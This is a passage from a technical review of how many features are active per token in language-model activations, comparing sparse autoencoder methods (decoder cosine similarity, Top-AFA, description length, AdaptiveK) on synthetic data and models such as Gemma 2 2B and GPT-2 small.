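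If the latents are f₁ and f₂, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when it is active alone. When both features are active, the two latents match the input equally well. Whichever one the SAE uses, it misses the other feature and has an error of 1. The expected error is

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Now keep the second latent at f₂ but replace the first with a mixture of 0.6 parts f₁ and 0.4 parts f₂, scaled to length one:

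l₁ = (0.6 f₁ + 0.4 f₂) / √0.52

This latent is the better match for both kinds of input. When only f₁ is active, the projection onto l₁ has squared length 0.36/0.52 = 0.692, so the error is 1 − 0.692 = 0.308. When both are active, the input has squared length 2 and its projection has squared length (0.6 + 0.4)²/0.52 = 1.923, for an error of 0.077. The expected error is

0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154

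The mixed latent is somewhat less accurate when f₁ is active alone, but its accuracy improves by much more when both features are active. The best possible mixture, about 0.62 and 0.38, lowers the error only to 0.153.

This calculation holds the second latent fixed, although the mixed latent makes it unnecessary. If both latents can change, the SAE can reduce its error to zero by using f₁ as one latent when f₁ is active alone and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 as the other when both features are active.

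Whether this dictionary is wrong is debatable. Because the strengths never vary, the activations take only two non-zero values, and nothing in them shows that one is a sum of two features. On-or-off features cause the same problem for the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues. If the strengths of f₁ and f₂ varied independently, a single latent could no longer reconstruct both features exactly, and we would have reason from the data to count two. The example shows that a low L0 favours mixing, but its true L0 of 1.2 comes from how we described the data, not from the data themselves.

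### A general theorem and its limits

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of orthogonal features. They consider a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, no biases and tied weights, so each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction. They prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error if, on some fraction of inputs, latent i fires and feature j is active but latent j is not among the K latents the SAE selects. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the correct dictionary.

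The proof tilts latent i slightly towards feature j:

l_i = (f_i + ε f_j) / √(1 + ε²)

Let m_i and m_j be the strengths of the two features. On inputs where the SAE omits feature j, the error from these two features changes from m_j² to

(m_j − ε m_i)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, this is a reduction of about 2ε m_i m_j. The tilt increases the error on inputs where latent j also fires or where feature j is inactive, but only in proportion to ε², so the reduction is larger when ε is small enough.

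The strengths are positive, so a small positive tilt always helps. The theorem therefore implies that latents mix in positive amounts of other features, however the features are correlated, but the experiments contradict this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation between the first feature and the others from −0.5 to 0.5 in their smaller model, which had five features and an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2. The latents for the other features mixed in a positive amount of the first feature when the correlation was positive, a negative amount when it was negative, and none when it was zero. In a remark after the proof, they state that the tilt is negative for features that tend not to fire together, but this does not follow from their formula, whose sign does not depend on the correlation.

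The decoder bias could explain the difference, because the trained SAEs had one and the SAE in the theorem does not. Suppose latent i fires with strength z_i, and let r be the strength of feature j on inputs where the SAE omits it, and zero otherwise. If the decoder direction of latent i includes an amount ε of f_j, and the bias includes an amount b, the error along f_j is the average of

(r − b − ε z_i)²

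Choosing b and ε to minimize this is ordinary linear regression, and the best tilt is

ε = Cov(z_i, r) / Var(z_i)

The tilt now has the same sign as the covariance. Without a bias, the regression line must pass through the origin, so the best tilt is the average of z_i r divided by the average of z_i², and this tilt cannot be negative. An SAE without a bias therefore mixes features that occur together only by chance. Adding a bias can account for their average contribution, so the SAE mixes only what is left.

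How the SAE selects its latents also matters. The experiments used BatchTopK, which applies nearly the same threshold to every input. As a result, if two features fire independently, latent i is no more likely to fire when the SAE omits feature j, so the covariance is about zero. A TopK SAE omits feature j only when K other latents activate more strongly, so other latents tend to be firing when it omits the feature. By this calculation, a TopK SAE should mix even independent features somewhat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK too, but did not test this.

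The theorem also doesn't identify the true L0, which is an average. Its condition holds whenever some input has more than K active features, and if the count varies, many inputs have more than the average. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a TopK SAE mixes features at any K below the maximum count. But it doesn't give the amount of mixing, and a tiny amount would make no practical difference.

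Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added superposition to the five-feature model by letting the feature directions overlap slightly. With L0 set to 1.9, the SAE still mixed features according to the sign of their correlation. They used 1.9 because an L0 of 1.8 together with the overlap damaged the SAE too much.

### When the correct L0 is not enough

Training at the true L0 worked perfectly on 50 orthogonal features, but it can fail on harder data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

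When every feature was equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activation independently.) Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as they are in language models, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, almost all of them frequent features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing their reconstruction errors would not have revealed this difference.

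TopK's success on equally frequent features fits the theorem if the predicted mixing is small. The number of active features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a TopK SAE with K = 20 omits nearly two active features on average. Spread over 3,200 features, this would tilt each latent towards any one other feature by less than 0.001, and the total tilt would leave the latent's cosine similarity with the true direction above 0.99. This is a rough estimate, because the theorem assumes orthogonal features.

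The test data probably have more interference between features than a language model's activations do. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on a linear reading has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45 of a typical feature's strength. For 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.21. The failures show that a correct L0 and dictionary size do not guarantee the correct features, but given this difference in interference, they don't show that SAEs fail on Gemma.

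A smaller experiment by Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, illustrates what happens when L0 is too high. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so about 1.1 of the stored features were active on average. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some latent was at least 0.9.

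| k | Squared error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. With 13 latents in an eight-dimensional space, an SAE can reconstruct almost any activation, so training for low error does little to make it find the right directions. The smallest k Bal tried, 4, is well above the average count, but few inputs have more than four active features. This suggests that a TopK SAE can recover the features when k is near the maximum count rather than the average.

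### SynthSAEBench

The synthetic models above have few features or unrealistically simple ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Some features fire much more often than others, as in language. About two thirds of them form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" cannot fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

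They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They used fewer latents than there are features because they assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer. They scored each SAE on how closely its latents matched the directions of true features, and on whether its latents fired at the right times. An SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, in Bal's SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 recovered features had a latent that never fired for them. Each of these two features pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature and shared a latent with it, and that latent fired only for the other feature.

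To measure whether latents fire at the right times, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell, with latents missing many occurrences of their features at low L0 and often firing when the feature was absent at high L0.

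The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. The best SAE at any L0, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear classifier to identify these features, but the SAEs did not learn to use it fully.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso considered an L0 of 25 a good setting for most types, well below the true L0 of 34. This need not contradict their earlier results, because an SAE with room for only a quarter of the features may need fewer latents per token. But even if we could find the L0 at which an SAE works best, it might not equal the model's true L0.

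Matching Pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs were best at both matching the true features' directions and firing correctly, although their error was high. A sparsity–reconstruction curve would therefore have ranked Matching Pursuit SAEs above the type that best recovered the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso investigated why Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, have such a low error. They kept L0 at 25 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and the other types of SAE reconstructed the activations less well, as expected. Matching Pursuit SAEs instead reconstructed them better while recovering the features less well. They seem to use the accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error with latents that do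 not correspond to active features. In Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B, an SAE based on matching pursuit harmed the model's predictions least. That SAE may have found better features, but it may also just have approximated the activations more efficiently.

Correlated features had a similar but milder effect. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, most types of SAE explained more of the variance, while their F1 scores fell slightly. We would expect this if the SAEs reduced their error by mixing features that fire together. Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance, apparently because more of their latents stopped firing. The model's settings, including the number of features and the strength of their correlations, are guesses about language models, but the overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the correlations, feature frequencies and hierarchy depth.

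## Attempts to infer the count in real language models

We don't know a language model's true features, so we can't check an SAE's L0 against a true value as we can on synthetic data. Researchers have instead looked for signs in SAEs or in the activations that an L0 is right. The most direct attempt suggests about 200 active features per token in two small models. A method based on the length of the activation gives about 2,000 for GPT-2 small, but for reasons that have little to do with how many features are active. Other methods either use a preset range or give no figure for a language model.

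### Overlap between decoder directions

On synthetic data, an SAE with the wrong L0 learns latents that mix several features. If one feature leaks into many latents, those latents share a component and point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the decoder pairwise cosine similarity:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The method is to train SAEs with different L0 values and look for the one that gives the lowest c_dec.

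A short calculation supports the idea. Suppose the features f₁, f₂ and so on are orthogonal to one another and to a further feature g, and each latent has learned its own feature plus some amount γᵢ of g:

dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

The cosine similarity of latents i and j is then γᵢγⱼ. Without mixing, all pairwise similarities are zero, and so is c_dec. If two latents each contain 0.3 of g, their similarity is 0.09 and c_dec is positive.

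This shows that leakage of a shared feature raises c_dec, but it doesn't show that leakage is smallest at the true L0. A low c_dec also doesn't rule out mixing. If one latent merges f₁ with f₂ and another merges f₃ with f₄, the two latents are still orthogonal. Principal components, the orthogonal directions in which data vary most, have a c_dec of zero whether or not they match any feature.

The evidence that c_dec is lowest at the true L0 is experimental. On the synthetic data with 50 features, c_dec averaged over five random seeds was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap, and the lowest point stayed roughly where it was.

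### Whether the true directions are nearly orthogonal

The calculation assumes that the true feature directions are orthogonal, but in superposition they can't all be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the overlaps between true features are random, with a variance of about 1/d, and that mixing typically has a larger effect than these overlaps.

Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so even a perfect dictionary of such directions would have that c_dec. Adding 0.1 of one shared feature to every latent would raise c_dec by only about 11%. Adding it to a tenth of the latents would affect one pair in a hundred and raise c_dec by about 0.1%. The measure can therefore detect a few features leaking into most latents, or a great many smaller leaks at once, but not isolated mixing.

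The overlaps in a real model may not be random either. Features that occur together may have similar directions. If one feature fires only alongside another, the activations don't determine the angle between them. Choosing a different angle changes c_dec but not the number of active features.

If these overlaps add the same amount to c_dec at every L0, they don't change where its lowest point falls. The experiment in 40 dimensions is some evidence that the lowest point stays in place, but it was a mild test. It had only 1.25 features per dimension, whereas an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B has 14 latents per dimension. The overlaps in the experiment were also unrelated to which features fired together.

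### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They trained three SAEs at each L0, each on 500 million tokens of text. In both models, c_dec is high at very low L0, falls steeply, and levels off near an L0 of 200. Llama's curve then has a clear lowest point, much like the synthetic curve. Gemma's curve stays almost flat over a long range that includes its lowest point.

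Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the bend as their guide instead of the lowest point, which the synthetic tests support. They give no formula for locating the bend. The main reason for preferring it is that the SAEs also do best on probing tasks there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each SAE. c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 250–300 for the JumpReLU SAEs. Since both types were trained on activations from the same layer, this difference comes from the SAEs and not from the model. They put the correct L0 for this layer at 200–250.

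They also found signs that no single L0 suits every latent. They projected activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs and plotted histograms of the projections. A latent that mixes many features should overlap somewhat with most activations, which widens the peak around zero. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second hump appeared at large positive values. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. A high L0 degrades JumpReLU SAEs less, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

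Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the exact optimum. They recommend using it alongside other tests when available. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled tasks for testing an SAE.

The agreement between Gemma and Llama is also weaker evidence than it looks, because shared settings could have produced similar bends. The models have similar dimensions (2,304 and 2,048), and the SAEs have the same number of latents. Any such curve has a lowest point somewhere, so a control on data without sparse features would help, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not run one.

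They also tried to find the best L0 during a single training run. Their procedure starts with a high L0, changes it slightly every 100 steps, and uses the resulting change in c_dec to set the next step. It is biased towards lower values so that it can cross the flat part of the curve. The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The curve is shallow near the best L0, so it is easy to go too low, and an SAE may not recover from that.

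### How dictionary size changes the best L0

An SAE with too few latents to represent all the features should also use fewer latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data, expecting them to learn the 25 most frequent features, which account for 7.6 of the 11 that are active on average. (The published firing probabilities again give slightly lower totals, but the ratio is the same.) The SAEs had the lowest c_dec with about 7.6 latents active per token, and their latents matched single features best near that value, though they still mixed in some features that had no latent of their own.

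The figure of 200 for Gemma therefore applies to a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and the model's count could be higher. Each feature left out of the dictionary would rarely be active, but together they could raise the count. In OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, firing rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to a latent's rank. If Gemma's features followed the same pattern, the best L0 would grow with the logarithm of the dictionary size. It would be about 270 for a dictionary ten times larger, and a little over 400 for one a thousand times larger. These rough extrapolations suggest that the count could be twice as high without contradicting the measurements.

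### Performance on probing tasks

Sparse probing tests SAEs without using the angles between their latents. For a labelled property of text, such as its language, researchers pick the few latents that best predict the label and train a classifier on only those. If the SAE has isolated the property in one latent, the classifier should predict the label well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). In both Gemma and Llama, the classifiers performed best near an L0 of 200, where c_dec also bends.

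This supports the estimate, but the two measures are not independent. They come from the same SAEs, and mixing affects both. The differences in F1 are also modest, with most of the plotted scores between about 0.78 and 0.84 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16 latents per task. The two measures match less well at high L0, where probes do much better on JumpReLU SAEs than on BatchTopK SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs do worse than supervised baselines, so the peak identifies the best of several imperfect SAEs.

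A probing classifier does best at the L0 where a latent's missed occurrences and false firings balance, and this L0 can be higher or lower than the true number of active features.

The best L0 can also depend on the task. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) compared several types of SAE on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. One test, from *SAEBench*, removes the latents most associated with a class of image, which should erase information about that class and preserve information about the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 381 scored higher than a Top-AFA SAE with an L0 of 1,184 when 20 latents were removed per class (0.45 against 0.17), but lower when 200 were removed (0.27 against 0.46).

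L0 may not be the cause, because a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 383 scored 0.10 and 0.46, the same pattern as the much denser Top-AFA SAE. But the reversal shows that which SAE looks best can depend on how many latents a test uses, so a peak near 200 on one kind of probing task is limited evidence about the best L0 for other uses.

### The length of the activation

Lee and colleagues start from the activation instead of the SAE. If all feature directions have length one, the squared length of an activation is

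‖x‖² = Σ zᵢ² + Σ zᵢzⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), with the second sum over all i ≠ j

For orthogonal directions the second sum is zero, so the squared length of the activation equals the sum of the squared feature strengths, ‖z‖². Otherwise each overlap is at most the coherence μ, and the second sum is at most μ(m − 1)‖z‖² in size. This gives

‖x‖² / (1 + μ(m − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − μ(m − 1))

The upper limit holds only if μ(m − 1) is below 1, and no overcomplete dictionary meets this condition. When m exceeds d, some non-zero z gives an activation of zero, so the length of the activation can't limit the strengths. Lee and colleagues used 12,288 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. A dictionary of that size has a coherence μ of at least 0.035, so μ(m − 1) is at least 429.

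The estimate can still be good when few features are active, because the number of active features, k, replaces m in the bound. For random directions and equal strengths, the typical error in ‖z‖² is about √(2/d), or 5% for GPT-2 small, however many features are active. But if active features tended even slightly to point the same way, the estimate would be much too high. If 100 features of strength 1 overlapped by 0.01 on average, the squared length would be 199 instead of 100.

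A more basic problem is that ‖z‖² equals the number of active features times their average squared strength, which we don't know. A squared length of 100 could come from one feature of strength 10, 100 features of strength 1, or 400 features of strength 0.5. Lee and colleagues derive a count only for the case where every strength is 0 or 1, which is unrealistic for the residual stream because its activations grow longer from layer to layer. If we doubled every activation, the estimated count would quadruple even though the same features were active.

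Lee and colleagues also built an SAE, Top-AFA, that uses the length to choose how many latents to keep. (AFA stands for approximate feature activation.) It sorts the latents by strength and keeps the number that brings the length of the latent vector closest to the length of the activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and its strongest latents are 8, 5, 3 and 3. The top three have a combined length of 9.9 and all four have 10.3, so Top-AFA keeps three. Training adds a penalty on the mismatch:

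λ(‖f‖ − ‖x‖)²

This loss does not favour a small number of latents. One latent of strength 10 and 400 latents of strength 0.5 match the length equally well, and more latents make reconstruction easier.

With λ = 1/32, Top-AFA reached an L0 of 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 in layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, more than twice the activations' 768 dimensions. Since 768 independent directions are enough to describe any activation exactly, a description that uses about 2,000 is not sparse. TopK SAEs with k = 1,024 had about the same error on these layers.

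Top-AFA removes the need to choose k, but its L0 still depends heavily on the choice of λ. In layer 6, L0 ranged from 315 at λ = 1/128 to 2,344 at λ = 1/16.

Stępień and colleagues report an L0 of 1,184 for Top-AFA on CLIP's image embeddings, so this is not an estimate for a language model. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance in those embeddings, while the JumpReLU SAE explained 98.6% using about a third as many latents. Most of Top-AFA's additional latents contributed very little to the reconstruction.

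### Description length

Another approach treats an SAE as a way to compress activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a friend the latents for each activation, along with one copy of the decoder. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the number of bits per activation is at most about

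L0 × (B + log₂ D)

log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify an active latent. A larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0 but requires more bits for each active latent, so the total number of bits can be lowest at an intermediate dictionary size.

They illustrate the formula with an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At seven bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation would take 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one of which is used at a time. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. The published figure seems to come from multiplying by seven where the formula adds seven. The SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while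 the other two lose nothing. The example takes the L0 of 65 as an input, so it does not estimate how many features are active.

Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable error, train SAEs of different sizes that all reach it, round the strengths as coarsely as the error allows, and choose the SAE whose description takes the fewest bits. They did this only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The chosen SAE had latents resembling pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

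The errors must be equal because an SAE can always use fewer bits by leaving out information, and one with no active latents needs none. With this requirement, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, the method can't be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary size, because SAEs of the same size with different L0 values have different errors. Researchers are also free to choose the acceptable error, and a stricter choice generally requires more latents.

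On a language model, the method might favour the largest dictionary available. Under OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4, an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 256 has the same error as one with about 17 million latents and k = 32. If each active latent's strength takes seven bits, the smaller dictionary needs 256 × (7 + 17) = 6,144 bits per token, and the larger one needs 32 × (7 + 24) = 992. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which become negligible per token once there are enough tokens. If the scaling law continued to hold, the preferred L0 would keep falling as researchers trained larger dictionaries.

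Description length gives a principled way to decide whether a combination of features should count as a feature of its own. Suppose two on-or-off features, A and B, each fire on 10% of inputs. An SAE can give each its own latent, or use three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. But if A and B are independent, the two-latent description is shorter, at 0.938 bits per input against 0.954. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, three latents need only 0.685 bits, while two still need 0.938. By this standard, "A and B" should have its own latent when the two features nearly always occur together, but not when they occur together only by chance.

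### Letting the count follow the text

The SAE in *AdaptiveK* chooses k for each text from a prediction of how complex the text is. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, considering qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation of the text's last token. A formula converts the predicted rating into k:

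k = 20 + 300 / (1 + exp(−s(c − 0.5)))

Here c is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s controls how steeply k rises. The researchers chose the limits of 20 and 320. A text of middling complexity gets k = 170 whether the model has 512 dimensions or 5,120, so these values are not estimates of how many features a model uses. (For Pythia-160M they report counts from 103 to 394, above the stated maximum, so the settings were probably not the same throughout.)

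These SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than SAEs with fixed k at a similar L0. This is some evidence that complex texts need more latents than simple ones, as the BatchTopK results suggest for individual tokens. We can't infer from this how many features either kind of text has, because a different range could produce the same advantage.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) proposes an autoencoder in which the count can vary between inputs, with no sparsity setting to tune. It is based on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent dimension a mean and a standard deviation σ, then draws a random value from that distribution. When a dimension doesn't help reconstruct an input, training pushes its σ towards 1 and its value becomes pure noise, whereas σ approaches 0 for the dimensions that do help. The model multiplies each value by 1 − σ before decoding,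 which removes the noisy dimensions for that input only. The count for an input is the number of dimensions with σ near 0.

Lu and colleagues prove that the best solutions recover the structure of certain data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces. In the model x = Az, if the strengths of k active features vary independently, the activations with those features fill a k-dimensional subspace, so its dimension is the count we want. But a feature that is only on or off adds no dimension, while noise could add many. The decoder can also be non-linear, so an active dimension need not correspond to a feature direction. They report sparser representations than ordinary SAEs on language-model activations without a higher reconstruction error, but this does not establish that the active dimensions are the model's features.

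### Stability across dictionary sizes

If a model has definite features, SAEs of different sizes should find many of the same ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted a direction as persistent if every larger SAE had a matching direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% persisted for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

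Persistence alone does not show that k is right, because SAEs with too low a k mix features that fire together, and SAEs trained on the same texts could all learn the same mixtures. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this by training SAEs on different collections of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions, whereas pairs of principal-component dictionaries shared at most 15%.

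Their experiments on feature splitting provide more evidence about k. Splitting occurs when several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a general latent in a smaller one. In the Google model's SAE with 512 latents, a single latent fired on most inputs that began with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of inputs that began with "ab". A separate latent had replaced it on those inputs, and its direction combined 0.85 of an "ab" direction with 0.36 of the general "a" direction. One latent could then represent both features, which lowers L0 but leaves an active feature uncounted.

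The general "a" latent recovered in much larger SAEs, but those SAEs also had a higher k. Peng and colleagues set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest. When they gave the small SAEs the same k as the largest, the temporary loss of the general latent no longer occurred. They conclude that too low a k may be the main cause of splitting.

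This suggests that 32 is too low for these embedding models, but doesn't show that 128 is correct. Peng and colleagues chose all these values, and in their simulations k needed to be appropriate but not exact. The result also doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, because one vector for a whole text may combine more features than one token's activation.

### The figures compared

The table gives the L0 or k associated with each method and how that number arose.

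| Method | Model | L0 or k | How the number arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in c_dec, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5; Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | about 200 | inferred from SAEs with 32,768 latents |
| Lowest c_dec, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | about 200 (BatchTopK), 250–300 (JumpReLU) | inferred, but depends on the type of SAE |
| Sparse probing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | same two models | about 200 | best performance on labelled tasks |
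| Top-AFA, Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layers 6–8 | 2,037–2,104 at λ = 1/32; 315–2,419 at other values | matches the length of the activation; depends on λ |
| Top-AFA, Stępień and colleagues | CLIP, image embeddings | 1,184 | same method, not a language model |
| Description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues | none (tested on images of digits) | no estimate | needs SAEs with equal error |
| Text complexity, *AdaptiveK* | models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters | 20–320 | range set by hand |
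| Stability across sizes, Peng and colleagues | two text-embedding models | 32 seems too low; 128 avoids the splitting | values set by hand |

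## How the count changes with the definition of an active feature

Each SAE latent is either zero or nonzero, so we can count the active ones directly. A model's own features may include many whose strengths are small but not zero, and then the count depends on the threshold below which we ignore them. It also depends on whether we treat "dog" and "golden retriever", or the two coordinates of a circle, as one feature or two.

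### One activation, several counts

Suppose an activation is a sum of infinitely many features with orthogonal directions and strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths, π²/6 or about 1.64. The six strongest features account for 90% of this, but it takes 61 to account for 99% and 608 for 99.9%. Accounting for all but a fraction ε of the squared length takes about 0.6/ε features, so the count keeps growing as ε shrinks.

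Other patterns of strengths give much steadier counts:

| Strengths | Features for 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| eleven features of strength 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 6 | 61 | 608 |

The activation in the first row is exactly sparse, because every strength outside a small set is zero. The other two are only approximately sparse, because a few features account for most of the length but the rest still have nonzero strengths.

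We could instead count every feature above a fixed strength, which in the last row gives 10 features at a cut-off of 0.1 and 100 at a cut-off of 0.01. The participation ratio avoids a cut-off:

(Σ |zᵢ|)² / Σ zᵢ²

This count equals k when k features have equal strength. For the last row, it is 34 if we stop the list at 1,000 features and 58 if we stop at 10,000, so it depends on how many weak features the list includes.

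### What theorems need when small strengths remain

Candès's guarantee for basis pursuit also covers approximately sparse vectors. Under the same restricted isometry condition, and without noise, the recovered strengths ẑ satisfy

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C · ‖z_tail‖₁ / √k

where z_tail is what remains of z after removing its k largest entries, and C is a constant of at least 2. Here k is a number we choose, subject to what the dictionary allows, and not the number of active features. If we stop the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, … at 10,000 features, the strengths beyond the hundredth add up to 4.6. With k = 100, the theorem can at best promise an error below 0.92, when the whole of z has length 1.28. With k = 1,000 the promise improves to 0.15, but a dictionary that satisfies the condition at this k needs several times as many dimensions.

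Weak features are a bigger problem for methods that must also find the dictionary. The algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra links two activations when their inner product exceeds 1/2. If both contain a feature at strength 0.1, that feature adds only 0.01 to the inner product, so the algorithm cannot use it to link them. It can treat weak features as noise only if there are few enough of them. Shi and colleagues point out that the usual sparse-recovery bounds do not directly cover an activation with a dense component added to the sparse sum.

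### Weak activations in trained SAEs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, checked whether latents mean the same thing when they fire weakly. They chose four latents with simple interpretations from the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus then rated how well the text fitted the interpretation for about 1,000 activations of each latent. The fit was good for strong activations and got worse as they weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent seemed to fire weakly for other San Francisco landmarks.

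These weak activations may or may not belong in the count. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or that a latent might fire weakly for ideas related to its main one. In both cases the weak activations represent something real. But they could also come from interference, or from an SAE that has not separated its features properly, and then L0 is too high. The researchers expect very weak activations to mean little. They found that rounding these to zero could improve the fit without substantially increasing the reconstruction error, but they did not report how much this lowered L0. *Llama Scope* (2024) notes that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs remove weak activations by design.

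Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested how much active latents affect the model's output. They used an SAE for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. They ranked the latents by average activation over the input, then set half as many latents as were active on the last token to zero at every token. Removing the weakest latents left the answers almost unchanged, with an F1 score (here the word overlap with the correct answer) of 99.8%. Removing the same number of the strongest latents lowered the score to 58.5%.

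This does not show that the model can do without all its weak latents, because a long passage activates many different latents and Shu and colleagues removed only a small share of them. A latent that fires strongly on a single token can also have a low average activation. Activation strength also predicts a latent's influence on the output imperfectly. Removing the latent with the highest average activation lowered F1 to 97.0%, whereas removing the one with the largest estimated effect on the output lowered it to 82.7%.

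A large share of an activation's length can also have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of highest variance at one site in a model had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

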